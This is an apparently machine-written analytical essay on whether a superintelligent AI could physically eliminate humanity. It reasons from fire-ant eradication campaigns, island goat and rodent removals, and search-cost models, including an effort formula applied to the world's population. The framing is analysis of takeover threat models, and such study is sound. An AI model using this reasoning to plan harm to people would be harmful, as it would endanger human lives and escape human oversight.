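# Physical constraints on a highly capable agent's ability to eliminate a less capable population

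## The question, and the two lessons drawn from ants

To destroy a population, an agent has to reach its members with something that kills them, and do so faster than they can hide, adapt or breed. These physical constraints apply to any agent, however intelligent, and meeting them takes material, transport and time. People who study risks from artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how far intelligence can reduce these requirements. Some writers expect that an AI system much more intelligent than people could kill everyone, while others doubt that its intelligence would enable it to. The evidence comes largely from pest control, island conservation, and the history of extinctions and conquest.

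The debate is usually about a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Robert Hart, in Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* with popularizing the word. Nobody has observed a superintelligence in conflict with a weaker species, so writers reason from the existing gap in intelligence between people and ants.

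People are far more intelligent than ants but have not eliminated them. Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, estimate that there are 19.8 quadrillion ants (19.8 × 10¹⁵), with a standard error of 5 quadrillion. They pooled 489 field studies, multiplied the density of ants in leaf litter in each major type of habitat by the habitat's total area, and added estimates for ants in trees and for workers that stay in the nest. That is about 2.5 million ants for every living person, according to Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*.

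The count is probably low, because it leaves out boreal forests and ants that live underground, and it uses the lowest published figure for workers in the nest. Fayle and Klimes mention one bias in the other direction, since ant specialists may prefer to sample undisturbed land. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, later estimated that ants make up about a tenth of the roughly 200 million tonnes of dry soil-arthropod mass. Carbon is about half of dry mass, so that is some 10 million tonnes of carbon, close to the 12.3 million that Schultheiss and colleagues calculated.

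### The flooded anthill and the surviving ants

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a well-known version of the comparison in a Reddit question-and-answer session, reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015). He asked readers to imagine running a hydroelectric project with an anthill in the area to be flooded. The engineer has nothing against ants, but they drown anyway. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists tells the story with bulldozers and a new suburb, and states the premise that "intelligence yields power", because a smarter organism can reshape its surroundings more effectively to suit its goals. In this anthill argument, people take the place of the ants, and a large enough gap in power is fatal to the weaker side even if the stronger side feels no hatred.

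The survival argument starts from the same gap in intelligence but reaches the opposite conclusion. People are far more intelligent than ants, yet 20 quadrillion ants are still alive, so intelligence alone is not enough to eliminate a population.

One objection to the survival argument is that people have never tried to eliminate ants. A commenter made this point in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Help me to understand AI alignment*, writing "We haven't even tried" and noting that people kill ants only when ants get in the way. The commenter was arguing that a very capable AI would not necessarily kill everyone, but the point also weakens the survival argument, because survival is evidence of an enemy's weakness only if the enemy attacked. Governments have targeted single ant species in particular places, such as fire ants in the United States and Australia, but never ants as a whole.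 The survival of ants therefore leaves open whether people could eliminate them.

The anthill argument also has a gap, because an indifferent project eliminates a population only if it covers everywhere the population lives. A reservoir kills the ants in one valley but leaves those in the next unharmed. Fayle and Klimes cite an estimate that people have modified 55% of the world's ice-free land habitats, yet quadrillions of ants remain. Construction may well have reduced their numbers. In the trap data that Schultheiss and colleagues compiled, urban green spaces had the lowest catches, about a sixth of those in savannas, though cities and savannas differ in many ways besides construction. Hawking had a reason to expect an AI's projects to spread widely. Citing the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, he told another reader that an extremely intelligent AI would probably seek more resources as a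 step towards whatever goal it had. That claim concerns what the AI would pursue. How much territory it could take, and how fast, depends on physical constraints that the anthill example doesn't address.

Both sides accept that the ants are there but disagree about what intelligence causes, and the wider argument about AI follows a similar pattern. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down what Lex Fridman's podcast guests said about AI risk into separate premises, then compared optimists with pessimists pair by pair. On existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements were about causes and 25.7% were about forecasts. Only 19.0% were about current facts, although these made up 38.6% of the premises. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of the field. Still, the result suggests that cases are worth studying, because they can narrow disagreements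 about causes.

### What counts as elimination

Extinction is the death of every member of a species. Eradication is the removal of every member from a defined area, which may be an island or a continent. The ant comparison blurs this distinction and treats ants as a single target, though they comprise more than 15,700 named species and subspecies. Eliminating all ants would therefore require thousands of extinctions, while flooding a valley would at most eradicate them from a small area until new colonies moved in.

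In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define the elimination of humanity in strict biological terms, as leaving no living member of *Homo sapiens*. A catastrophe that kills billions but leaves survivors does not qualify. They argue that because people live far apart, in different circumstances, and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, a process that wrecks global institutions would need some additional mechanism to eliminate the survivors.

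They treat disempowerment separately, as a population's lasting loss of control over its future, whether or not its members survive. People could be disempowered while remaining numerous and materially well off. The distinction affects how much effort an agent would need. An agent that merely wants people out of its way might settle for disempowerment, which does not require finding the last family on a remote island.

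The distance between killing nearly everyone and killing everyone is easy to underrate, because 99% and 100% look like neighbours. Take 8 billion people. A harm that kills 99% of them leaves 80 million, roughly the population of Germany. A second blow, just as deadly, leaves 800,000; a third leaves 8,000; a fourth leaves 80. Only the fifth brings the expected number below one. In general, if each round kills a fraction $p$ of those still alive, then bringing $N$ individuals down to one takes

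$$\frac{\ln N}{-\ln(1-p)}$$

rounds. On this reckoning the first 99% is about a fifth of the job. The same formula gives nine rounds for 20 quadrillion ants, against five for people, even though the ants outnumber people by millions to one. Sheer numbers are a poor guide to difficulty if the means of killing scales with the population.

Usually it does not, and the formula overstates the agent's chances because it assumes that each round works as well on the survivors as the previous round did on everyone. Many survivors are alive because they were in a refuge, a place that the harm did not reach, and the same harm will probably miss them again. Survivors are also more spread out, so each one takes more searching to find. And they breed between rounds, at a pace that depends on the generation time (the average age of parents when their offspring are born), which is decades for people and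 often weeks for insects.

However, the agent may only need to reduce the population to some number well above zero. The minimum viable population is the smallest number of individuals from which a species is likely to recover. Below it, accidents, inbreeding and the difficulty of finding a mate may kill off the species even if the agent stops hunting. Sienicki and Sienicki caution against equating falling below this threshold with extinction, because whether a population that can no longer reproduce itself dies out depends on biology, on the technology that remains and on what anyone does in the meantime.

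### Intelligence and power

The premise in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that intelligence yields power conflates the two, though they are distinct even in the suburb example. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) uses "intelligence" to mean a general ability to solve problems, which includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. Power is the ability to bring about effects in the world, even against resistance. The driver levels the anthill with a bulldozer, fuel and permission to clear the site, not by outthinking the ants. These depend on mines, refineries, factories and a land registry. All of this took intelligence, but it came from many people over generations.

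Adam Elkus's *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) makes this point against stories in which an AI outwits humanity from inside a computer. He borrows the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term "friction" for the way the world resists a plan, and argues that its greatest source is other people. His main example is Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it nearly alone and relied on a chain of informants, spies and officers who passed upward what their superiors wanted to hear. Elkus also cites public health authorities, who had enormous amounts of information but could not get Americans to wear masks. He concedes that none of this decisively refutes the catastrophe scenarios. Every example is about getting people to cooperate, so the argument applies only to the extent that an AI needs people to act for it.

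Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, offers a more general way to think about this. His essay is about the good that AI might do, chiefly in medicine, but its framework also applies here. In economics, the marginal return to a factor of production, such as labour or land, is how much more output one gets from a bit more of it. Amodei's example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. If each plane takes one pilot, the number of sorties is limited by whichever is scarcer, so with 100 planes a 101st pilot adds nothing. He proposes applying the same idea to intelligence. The marginal return to intelligence is how much more an agent achieves when it gets smarter and everything else stays the same. In symbols, it is $\partial A/\partial I$, where $A$ is what the agent achieves and $I$ is its intelligence. It can be large for one task and close to zero for another.

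Amodei lists five factors that could limit what intelligence achieves, as a shortage of planes limits what pilots can do. The outside world moves at its own speed, since cells and animals take time to grow, hardware takes time to build, and experiments often have to be done in sequence. Data may also be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and he doubts that a superintelligence would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some complex systems cannot be predicted far ahead. In a chaotic system an initial error $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $\varepsilon e^{\lambda t}$, so a forecast stays within a tolerance $\Delta$ only until $t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln(\Delta/\varepsilon)$. If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times more exact extend the forecast by about ten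 days, and measurements a million times more exact extend it by about twenty. Physical laws set the strictest limits, because nothing can travel faster than light and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Four of Amodei's five limits apply equally to a hostile AI, but the remaining one, constraints from humans, would take a different form. Amodei means laws, clinical trial rules and people's reluctance to change their habits, all of which a well-behaved AI would respect. An AI trying to kill people would not follow trial protocols, but it would face people trying to stop it, which medical researchers don't have to plan for.

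How much these limits constrain an agent depends on how long it has. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of them in the long run, such as building the accelerator or inventing an experiment that no longer needs live animals, but never to get around physical law. He rejects both the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. A LessWrong writer, in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, thinks he still gives the limits too much weight, and asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or circumvent most of them. That is a fair objection to treating any bottleneck as permanent. But a five-year delay would only postpone a cure, while in an attempt at elimination it would give the targets five more years to notice and respond.

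Sienicki and Sienicki come at the same gap from the side of the AI system. High scores on cognitive tests, they argue, do not establish danger, because what a system can bring about also depends on its agency (whether it selects and carries out actions or only answers questions), its resources, its authority to act for others, and its coordination with other systems and organizations. They write effective power as

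$$P_{\text{effective}} = F(c, a, r, d, k;\, \eta),$$

where $c$ is cognitive capability, $a$ autonomy, $r$ access to resources, $d$ delegated authority, $k$ coordination, and $\eta$ the surrounding institutions and controls. They leave $F$ unspecified, and the preprint is a conceptual analysis without measurements, so nobody can calculate anything with it. Its use is as a warning against reading $P$ off $c$. The warning cuts both ways. A brilliant system whose outputs nobody acts on may change little, and a mediocre one in charge of something important may change a great deal. Nor does a lack of tools make a system harmless, since people may do what it recommends.

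### Six questions for any case

The marginal return to intelligence is hard to judge in the abstract. It gets easier with a real population and a real campaign, where one can ask:

1. What did the agent have to reach? One valley, a continent and every refuge on Earth are different undertakings.
2. With what material, and how much of it? Better planning can cut waste, but something still has to arrive at the target.
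3. How did the agent find its targets, in particular the last ones?
4. How long did it take, compared with the target's generation time and with the time its defenders needed to respond?
5. What did the agent itself depend on? People who wanted every ant dead would have to reckon with losing animals that spread seeds and, by one estimate that Schultheiss and colleagues cite, dig up as much as 13 tons of soil per hectare each year. An AI system depends on chips, electricity and, for now, the people who supply both.
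6. What did better knowledge change? Sometimes a discovery makes a hopeless campaign feasible with the same budget. Sometimes everyone already knows what to do, and the money goes on doing it over every hectare.

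## The campaigns against fire ants in the United States and Australia

The red imported fire ant, *Solenopsis invicta*, is a South American insect that has a painful sting and spreads in soil, nursery plants and cargo. The United States began fighting it and the closely related black imported fire ant in 1957, and had given up on eradication by the mid-1980s. Australia began its campaign in 2001 and has not finished. These campaigns come closest to testing the ant comparison because people deliberately attacked the ants in both.

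### The American campaign

Imported fire ants entered the United States by accident around 1918, according to Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) testimony to Congress. By the start of 1957 they had reached more than 170 counties. *Development of Integrated Pest Management Programs for the Red Imported Fire Ant* (Drees and Gold, 2003) reports that Congress appropriated $2.4 million that year for a joint federal and state programme, which spread two long-lasting insecticides from the air. *The Deadly Spray* (Sports Illustrated, 1960) reported that the insecticides stayed lethal to invading fire ants for three to five years, possibly longer, and that one of them turned into something even more poisonous inside animals' bodies. Worries about wildlife and contaminated food ended this phase of the programme in the early 1960s.

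The programme then switched to a bait of food mixed with a small dose of poison, which foraging workers carry back to the nest. Between 1962 and 1978 it treated 140 million acres (57 million hectares), counting repeat treatments of the same ground. The distinct area was about 46.6 million acres (19 million hectares).

The total cost is hard to establish. An opinion article, CounterPunch's *Red Fire Ant Wars* (2024), puts spending on the bait at about $50 million over more than 132 million acres, or about 38 cents an acre. It says farmers paid, but the Texas Observer (1976) reported that the federal government covered half the cost.

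By the late 1960s researchers were finding residues of the bait in the environment and in other animals, and it proved toxic to estuarine life. The EPA cancelled its registration after a 1977 report that it might cause cancer. The ants kept spreading. They had colonized 270 million acres by the time the Los Angeles Times published *Pesky Fire Ant Defies Eradication Efforts*, in which the researcher Stan Diffie said that people could control fire ants with the technology of the day but not eradicate them. Drees and Gold put the ants' range at 128 million hectares (316 million acres) across nine southeastern states. The total area ever treated with the bait equals about 15% of that range.

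Whether this counts as a failed eradication depends on the programme's aim, which sources describe differently. *On the Eradication of Imported Fire Ants* (Lofgren and Weidhaas, 1972) describes the aim in 1957 as control and containment within the ants' existing range. Sports Illustrated wrote that Congress had voted the money for "eradication", and Drees and Gold use both words. The ants' range grew, so the programme failed by either standard. But nobody ever treated the whole infested area, so the programme is a weaker test of what a determined government could do than the acreage suggests.

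### Why the ants came back

*Improving invasive ant eradication as a conservation tool* (Hoffmann, Luque and colleagues, 2016) lists three preconditions for eradication, taken from earlier work on invasive species. The method must put every individual at risk, it must at every density kill faster than the population grows, and no immigrants may arrive.

The American campaign met neither the first condition nor the third. Colonies that crews missed or had not reached could produce new queens, which fly, drift on the wind, and ride on cars, trucks and trains. *How to Plan, Implement, and Evaluate a Spot-Eradication Program* (Drees 2014) explains that existing methods require treating all infested land, because an untreated patch within miles will reinfest the rest. The University of Tennessee calls the reasons for the failure debatable but also points to reinvasion, noting that the pesticides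 killed ants well enough but the ants returned.

Broad treatments also kill native ants, which would otherwise compete with newly arrived fire ants for food. Losing these competitors probably made it easier for fire ants to return. The Texas A&M AgriLife Extension Service (2011) considers preserving such native species the best long-term answer to fire ants. This advice is consistent with the history, but it does not establish how much of the reinvasion was due to the loss of competitors.

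The insecticides were then withdrawn, each for good reason, but the persistence that made the first ones dangerous to wildlife had also kept new queens from settling. Drees and Gold note the same trade-off in current products. A long-lasting contact insecticide keeps fire ants from reinvading while it remains active, but it kills nearly every ant species and carries more environmental risk. Killing fire ants could also increase crop damage, because they eat crop pests. The Texas Observer cited a study of one area of Louisiana where, after the bait had killed most of the ants, crop losses to sugarcane borers reached 69% that year.

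The United States now tries to stop fire ants from spreading further. APHIS's *2025 Annual Report Field Crop and Rangeland Ecosystem Pests* describes the federal inspection service's work with nurseries, including about 3,139 compliance agreements with businesses. In fiscal 2025, the service released one county in New Mexico from quarantine after three years of surveys found no fire ants.

### Australia's programme since 2001

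Australia found its first fire ants in Brisbane in 2001, when they stung a gardener badly enough to put him in hospital. Two unrelated infestations, one around the port and one around the suburb of Richlands, together covered more than 36,000 hectares and may already have been there for ten years. Wylie, Jennings and colleagues (2016) describe the response in *Eradication of two incursions of the Red Imported Fire Ant in Queensland*. The national plan had A$123 million and over 400 staff, and was meant to finish by June 2006. It combined repeated baiting with wide surveillance and controls on moving soil, plants and other materials that might carry ants.

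The plan worked at the port. Crews drew a boundary 2 km beyond every infested property and baited the 14,000 hectares inside it twelve times between November 2001 and April 2004. They also searched the land from 2 km to 5 km out. The last nest was found in February 2005. The programme has since genetically tested every fire ant colony it has sampled, and Wylie and colleagues report that none belonged to the port population. They claim eradication over 8,300 hectares. Hoffmann and colleagues add that ants from the larger Brisbane infestation have since moved into part of the cleared area.

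A second eradication succeeded at Yarwun, an industrial site in central Queensland where a worker reported a nest in 2006. Genetic tests indicated at least 11 colonies, founded by two or more queens from Argentina. Staff found the last nest six months after the first, and authorities declared the site clear in 2010. Australia has eradicated seven incursions besides the main one, all linked to ports and airports, according to HeadTopics' *Multiple-queen fire ant colony found in Auburn as NSW scales up response*.

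Richlands proved harder to clear, although new colonies there were rare by the end of 2004 and eradication looked on track. In June 2006 the programme shrank as planned, from 367 staff to 164 and from A$24.5 million a year to A$10.2 million. The next year staff found more than 90,000 colonies in a landfill, and others at former mines, all outside the declared zone. They widened the zone, but the budget did not grow to match. An independent review concluded in 2009 that eradication was impossible with the methods then in use, and the programme switched to containment while it developed better ones, such as helicopter cameras that detect likely mounds. It returned to eradication in 2015–16.

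Governments had spent A$367 million by 2017 and then committed A$411.4 million to a ten-year plan. A 2021 review found that this was not enough, but that eradication was still technically possible with major changes and more money. According to the summary on the Australian Department of Agriculture's *National Fire Ant Eradication Program reviews* page, the programme had slowed the ants' spread to about 4.9 km a year, against 48 km in the United States and 80 km in China. The comparison is rough because the three countries also differ in climate and traffic, but a tenfold gap is hard to attribute to those differences alone. Pianta, an advocate at the Invasive Species Council, writes in *Australia has already run the experiment of underfunding fire ant eradication* (2026) that experts had asked for at least A$200 million a year while governments spent about A$60 million, and that the infested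 area grew from 600,000 to 850,000 hectares.

The current plan has A$592.8 million for 2023 to 2027 and aims to free Australia of fire ants by 2032. *NFAEP End of Tranche 1 Assurance Gate 0 Strategic Review* (GHD, 2026), which the Queensland government commissioned from the consultancy GHD, rated the plan amber, meaning that success looked feasible but significant issues needed attention. The review did not cover whether eradication was technically feasible, so the rating concerns management. Funding after 2027 was uncertain, and the public mistrusted the programme's use of chemicals. Queensland runs a separate suppression taskforce, which had treated more than 185,000 hectares by July 2026 (Queensland Government, 2026).

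Meanwhile, new ants keep arriving. In September 2026 a trap at a logistics centre in Enfield, Sydney, caught fire ants, and authorities restricted the movement of high-risk materials for kilometres around (The Queenslander, *Lockdown called after super pest found in city facility*, 2026). In November inspectors found a separate infestation in nearby Auburn, with a type of multiple-queen colony never before recorded in New South Wales. The federal agriculture minister said that officers had inspected nearly 350,000 commercial sea and air cargoes in the last financial year (The Queenslander, *Wider fire ant infestation found as taskforce announced*, 2026). Twenty-five years into the programme, Australia has repeatedly cleared small incursions but not the large one.

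### How often ant eradications succeed

The worldwide record is similar. Hoffmann and colleagues collected records of 316 campaigns against 11 species of ant. Of these, 144 succeeded, 74 failed and 98 had no known outcome, mostly because they were still running. The success rate among campaigns with known outcomes was 66%, compared with 86% for eradications of mammals from islands. A campaign counted as a success if two years of monitoring found no ants.

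Of the 137 successes with a recorded area, 122 covered less than 10 hectares. All the successes together cleared about 9,500 hectares, including 8,300 at the port of Brisbane. The other 143 average a little over 8 hectares each. Some later successes have been larger. 4CA's *Yellow Crazy Ant eradication milestone highlights need for continued federal funding* (2026) reports that a programme in Far North Queensland has cleared more than 1,255 hectares of yellow crazy ants in stages.

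The review's statistical model, based on 152 first attempts, found that the number of treatments, the active ingredient and the method of application affected the odds of success, but area had no significant effect. However, the model is a weak guide to large areas because it included so few of them. It leaves out unfinished campaigns, and large ones take longest to finish. The review also excludes the old spraying campaigns, including the failed American one and a failed Australian effort against Argentine ants over tens of thousands of hectares. Area may matter little among sites of up to a few hectares. At the scale of a region, the port of Brisbane is the only clear success in the review, and nobody has yet succeeded at the scale of a country with an established infestation.

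Success also depends on the species. Campaigns against the bigheaded ant succeeded in 49 of 56 finished cases, and those against the yellow crazy ant in 28 of 74. Most of the yellow crazy ant failures came from one large programme, many of them before it improved its methods. Hoffmann and colleagues cannot explain why a single treatment tends to clear bigheaded ants when fire ants and Argentine ants need many. All three usually live in dense populations with multiple queens, and nothing obvious in their biology predicts the difference.

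### The price of treating all land

A documented success gives a starting point for costing the elimination of every ant. On Marchena, an island in the Galápagos, a team eradicated the little fire ant at a total cost of $16,380 per hectare treated. The world has about 13 billion hectares of ice-free land, so at the same rate

$$\$16{,}380 \times 13 \times 10^{9} \approx \$213\ \text{trillion},$$

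which is roughly two years of the world's economic output. Marchena is small and remote, and a larger operation would surely be cheaper per hectare. Hoffmann and colleagues found a median of $822 for small Australian sites where workers spread bait by hand, counting only the bait and its delivery. That would bring the total to $11 trillion. At CounterPunch's figure for the American programme, under a dollar a hectare in the money of the time, one pass over all the land on Earth would cost about $12 billion, but that programme did not eradicate the ants.

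Bait is a small part of the cost. On Marchena it made up about 5%, while salaries, logistics and monitoring made up 75%. Producing enough bait would also be feasible. One common type is applied at 4 to 10 kg per hectare, so a single round over all ice-free land would take 52 to 130 million tonnes, mostly corn, and the world harvests more than a billion tonnes of corn a year. Spreading bait over every hectare repeatedly and then checking for survivors would be harder. Bait costs about as much to spread over a hectare with one nest as over a hectare with hundreds, and finding the last survivors usually takes the most effort.

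The multiplication leaves out most of what would make the job difficult:

- It prices one species at a time, and the campaigns in the review targeted only 11 out of thousands. A bait that one species carries home may not attract another.
- It treats land as flat. Many ants live in the forest canopy, and bait on the ground would miss those that never come down to feed.
- It assumes that cleared land stays clear. A worldwide campaign would have no outside from which ants could return, but only if it treated everywhere at nearly the same time. If it moved region by region, each finished region would border an unfinished one.
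- It puts no price on the damage. After a locust campaign in Madagascar with an insecticide that is also common in ant baits, researchers recorded harm to termites, and then declines in lizards and tenrecs (small insect-eating mammals) that had lost their food. Farms and forests would also lose the ants' work on seeds and soil.

The $213 trillion therefore covers only the easy part of eliminating ants, at a price that has been paid for a successful campaign. Even that is more than any government has considered spending for the purpose.

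### Which failures better knowledge would have cured

Some of these failures came from ignorance. American researchers first reported fire ant colonies with multiple queens in the early 1970s, well into the campaign. Such colonies can reach 500 mounds and 50 million ants per hectare, compared with the 50 to 75 mounds per hectare normal for the single-queen form. In Brisbane, managers cut staff in 2006 without knowing about the 90,000 colonies in the landfill. An agent that knew more would have kept searching, and might have eradicated the ants for far less than Australia has spent since. Knowledge can also reduce side effects. On Christmas Island, where crews were baiting yellow crazy ants, lures placed just outside the treated areas reduced the share of robber crabs killed by bait in those areas from 15% to 5%.

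Other failures happened even though people knew what to do. After the landfill discovery, the people running the programme knew they needed more money but did not get it, and Pianta's account of the years after 2021 describes the same problem on a larger scale. A reply to a petition in the Queensland Parliament says three reports also found mismanagement. The Parliament of Australia's *Chair's foreword* to a Senate inquiry criticises governments for keeping the response plan secret from the farmers and businesses whose livelihoods depend on it. A more intelligent manager might argue better for funds or win more trust, but would still need other people to agree.

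The American bait failed in a third way, because regulators withdrew it rather than accept the harm to other species and the possible risk to people. An agent that did not care about either could have kept using it, though it might still have failed with so much of the range untreated. Its advantage would have come from indifference, which does not require high capability.

The Australian programme also fell short in carrying out treatment. In 2024–25 it spent A$89.7 million on treatment, almost exactly its budget, but covered 577,289 hectares, 71% of its target. Each hectare cost about A$155 instead of the planned A$109. GHD attributes the programme's delays over its first two years to late funding, bad weather, too few workers and logistical disruption. Better forecasting and planning could have recovered some of the missing 239,000 hectares, but workers would still have had to treat that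 land.

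## Clearing goats and rats from islands: the cost of the last survivors

Conservationists clear goats, rats, mice and cats from islands to protect native plants and seabirds, and they usually succeed. Few land animals can cross the sea unaided, so islands have a natural quarantine that no fire ant programme had. Goat campaigns left unusually good records because hunters count what they shoot. We can see from them how the cost of killing each goat rose as the herd shrank.

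### Goats on Santiago and Isabela

Feral goats already lived in the Galápagos by 1835, and their grazing transformed the islands' plant life. The Galápagos National Park and the Charles Darwin Foundation launched Project Isabela in 1997. The project removed more than 140,000 goats from over 500,000 hectares for $10.5 million, according to *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011).

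Santiago (58,465 hectares) came first, partly as practice. Hunters killed 79,579 goats there, most of them on the ground with trained dogs. *Bio-Economics of Large-Scale Eradication of Feral Goats From Santiago Island, Galápagos* (Cruz, Carrion and colleagues, 2009) puts the cost at about $6.1 million over less than four and a half years. The last 1,000 goats accounted for $2.0 million of that, or $2,000 each. By subtraction, the other 78,579 cost about $52 each. Carrion and colleagues plot the whole cost curve, which shows that the final few goats cost more than $10,000 each. The team then spent another $467,064 searching the island after the last goat was gone, because it had no other way to confirm that none was left.

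Isabela, at 458,812 hectares, is eight times the size of Santiago but cost less to clear. Crews killed 62,818 goats there in two years for $4.1 million, 89% of them from helicopters. EcoAmericas' *Where eradication and conservation meet* (2006) lists their supplies as forty rifles, seventy dogs, two helicopters and hundreds of thousands of rounds of ammunition. The cost per goat was similar, at $65 on Isabela and $81 on Santiago, but the cost per hectare was $9 on Isabela and $110 on Santiago. Helicopters cover ground faster than people on foot, much of Isabela is open lava, and the staff had already learned the job on Santiago.

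The $9 figure understates the true cost because it is averaged over the whole island, even though goats survived in the south, where there is a small town. After the main project ended in March 2006, the park spent $318,000 removing 50 goats and 125 donkeys from the south, about $1,800 per animal, and it had still not finished in 2011.

The biologist Linda Cayot told Modern Farmer (*Exterminating the Goats of Galapagos*, 2013) that the last 5% of the goats in the Galápagos took as much effort as the first 95%. PestSmart, a pest-control website, reports that when ground hunters shot goats in a national park on Australia's Kangaroo Island, the first 164 cost about $70 each and the last 18 about $235 each. *Feral goat eradications on islands* (Campbell and Donlan, 2005) names failure to find the last goats as a common reason campaigns fail.

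### Judas goats

The Galápagos teams found many of the last goats by using other goats, which hunters call Judas goats. They caught a goat, sterilized it, fitted it with a radio collar and let it go. Goats are sociable, so it looked for other goats, and hunters followed the signal and shot any feral goats it had joined.

By January 2005 few goats were left anywhere on Isabela, and the team switched from hunting by helicopter to tracking more than 700 Judas goats. Over 465 days it checked on them 5,470 times. It shot 3,439 feral goats in their company and another 1,085 it came across during the same operations. When Judas goats joined each other, staff moved them to empty areas. The last feral goat in the north of the island died in December 2005, and the team left 266 Judas goats in place to reveal any it had missed.

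Some of the Judas goats were females with hormone implants that kept them in heat for long periods. Cruz and colleagues found that these females drew out the remaining males at a higher rate than usual, which probably made the Santiago campaign shorter and cheaper.

According to National Geographic's *Galápagos Monday*, earlier campaigns had also used Judas goats but took two or three decades to kill far fewer goats, partly because they used only a few dozen. Knowing the technique helped much less than having hundreds of collared goats and the helicopters to follow them. The technique also depends on the target's habits. Feral cats live mostly alone, so hunters have to find each one from paw prints, droppings and the remains of its prey.

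### Rats on South Georgia and mice on Gough

Sealing ships brought rats and mice to South Georgia, a glaciated island in the far South Atlantic, starting in the late 18th century. A British charity spread poisoned bait over 108,700 hectares in three phases between 2011 and 2015, and the whole project cost about £10 million, or about £92 per hectare. The cost per rat can't be calculated because rats die out of sight in burrows.

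South Georgia's glaciers made the work easier. Martin and Richardson explain in *Rodent eradication scaled up* that rodents could not cross the larger glaciers, so the island held many separate populations. The team could clear one, check the result and return in a later season for the next, without rats recolonising the cleared area. *Ridding an island of rats and mice in the South Atlantic*, a notice from ACAP, an international agreement on albatrosses and petrels, reports that the bait killed birds of seven species, all of which appear to have recovered within five years. The South Georgia Heritage Trust declared the island free of rodents in May 2018, after more than a decade of planning and work, according to the Government of South Georgia's *South Georgia Heritage Trust Declares South Georgia Rodent Free* (2018).

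Gough Island, also in the South Atlantic, is only 6,500 hectares. Its mice eat seabird eggs and chicks, and sometimes adult birds. The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB) and its partners planned for over a decade before spreading bait between June and August 2021. They covered the whole island twice and then much of the lowlands a third time. By August their cameras had detected no mice for weeks, but in December a camera filmed one. The Gough Island Restoration Programme's *News Update* (2021) announced the sighting and later reported four more mice in two other places.

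The attempt to exterminate the mice on Gough Island cost more than £9 million, according to Science Times' *Gough Island Mice Still At Large* (2021). Demotivateur's *Un plan à 12,6 millions d'euros pour exterminer les souris* lists a budget of £10.5 million and about 200 tonnes of bait.

| Campaign | Area (hectares) | Animals killed | Duration | Cost | Cost per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
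| Goats, Santiago | 58,465 | 79,579 | 64 months | $6.4 million | $110 |
| Goats, Isabela (south not cleared) | 458,812 | 62,818 | 24 months | $4.1 million | $9 |
| Rats and mice, South Georgia | 108,700 | no count | three phases, 2011–2015 | £10 million | about £92 |
| Mice, Gough (failed) | 6,500 | no count | three months, after a decade of planning | £9–10.5 million | about £1,400–1,600 |

The Santiago and Isabela rows use figures from Carrion and colleagues' table, which gives costs in 2009 dollars and covers a slightly longer period on Santiago than Cruz and colleagues' paper does.

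The eradication on Gough Island cost about as much as the one on South Georgia, which covered nearly 17 times the area. Bringing a ship, helicopters and a trained crew to a remote island is expensive, however small the island is.

The mice were nearly eradicated. Staff have since sampled more than 250 mice from the southern half of the island, and genetic tests on some of them, reported in RSPB's *Island Restoration News* (2024), suggest that they descend from an extremely small number of survivors. Nobody had managed to sample the rugged northern half. The birds still benefited greatly. The share of Tristan albatross breeding attempts that successfully raised a chick rose from an average of 30.2% over the previous twenty years to 75.5% soon afterwards. This would have been a great success if the goal had been only to reduce the number of mice, but the survivors are breeding, and the RSPB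 intends to try again.

### A model of random search

A simple model shows why the last animals cost so much. Suppose hunters search an island at random, and let $c$ be the total area they search divided by the area of the island. With $c = 1$ they have done one complete sweep's worth of searching, though they will have covered some ground twice and missed some altogether. Now split the work into many small searches, each covering a fraction $\delta$ of the island. A goat escapes any one of them with probability $1-\delta$, and escapes all $c/\delta$ of them with probability

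$$(1-\delta)^{c/\delta} \approx e^{-c}.$$

If the island starts with $N$ goats, the expected number of survivors is $N e^{-c}$. Each sweep removes about 63% of whatever is left. The hunters do the same amount of work each time and find fewer goats, so the cost per goat is inversely proportional to the number remaining. The hundredth-from-last goat costs ten times as much as the thousandth-from-last. (A few methods get cheaper as numbers fall, but none that relies on searching.)

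Take 1,000 goats. Removing 99% of them takes $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ sweeps, which leaves ten. After 6.9 sweeps the expected number of survivors is one, but there is still a 63% chance that at least one goat is alive. The probability that none is left is

$$P_0 = (1-e^{-c})^N \approx \exp(-N e^{-c}),$$

and for this to reach 95% the hunters need

$$c \approx \ln N + 2.97,$$

which is about 9.9 sweeps. More than half the work comes after 99% of the goats are dead.

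For 8.2 billion targets, roughly the number of people alive, the same formula gives about 26 sweeps. Multiplying the population by eight million multiplies the effort per hectare by only 2.6. The total effort for $N$ targets over an area $A$ is $A(\ln N + 2.97)$, so it grows in proportion to the area but only with the logarithm of the number of targets.

This helps to explain why population counts matter so little in practice. EcoAmericas put Isabela's herd at 120,000, almost twice the number that hunters eventually killed, but a planner using that figure would have misjudged the number of sweeps needed by only about 0.65. Marion Island, in the Southern Ocean, had just over 2,000 cats in the 1970s. Eliminating them took from 1977 to 1991, according to Primera Hora's *Llevaron cinco gatos a una isla para acabar con los ratones*. Eliminating Santiago's far larger herd of goats took about five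 years. Cats are harder to find than goats, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that a small population can take longer to eliminate than a large one.

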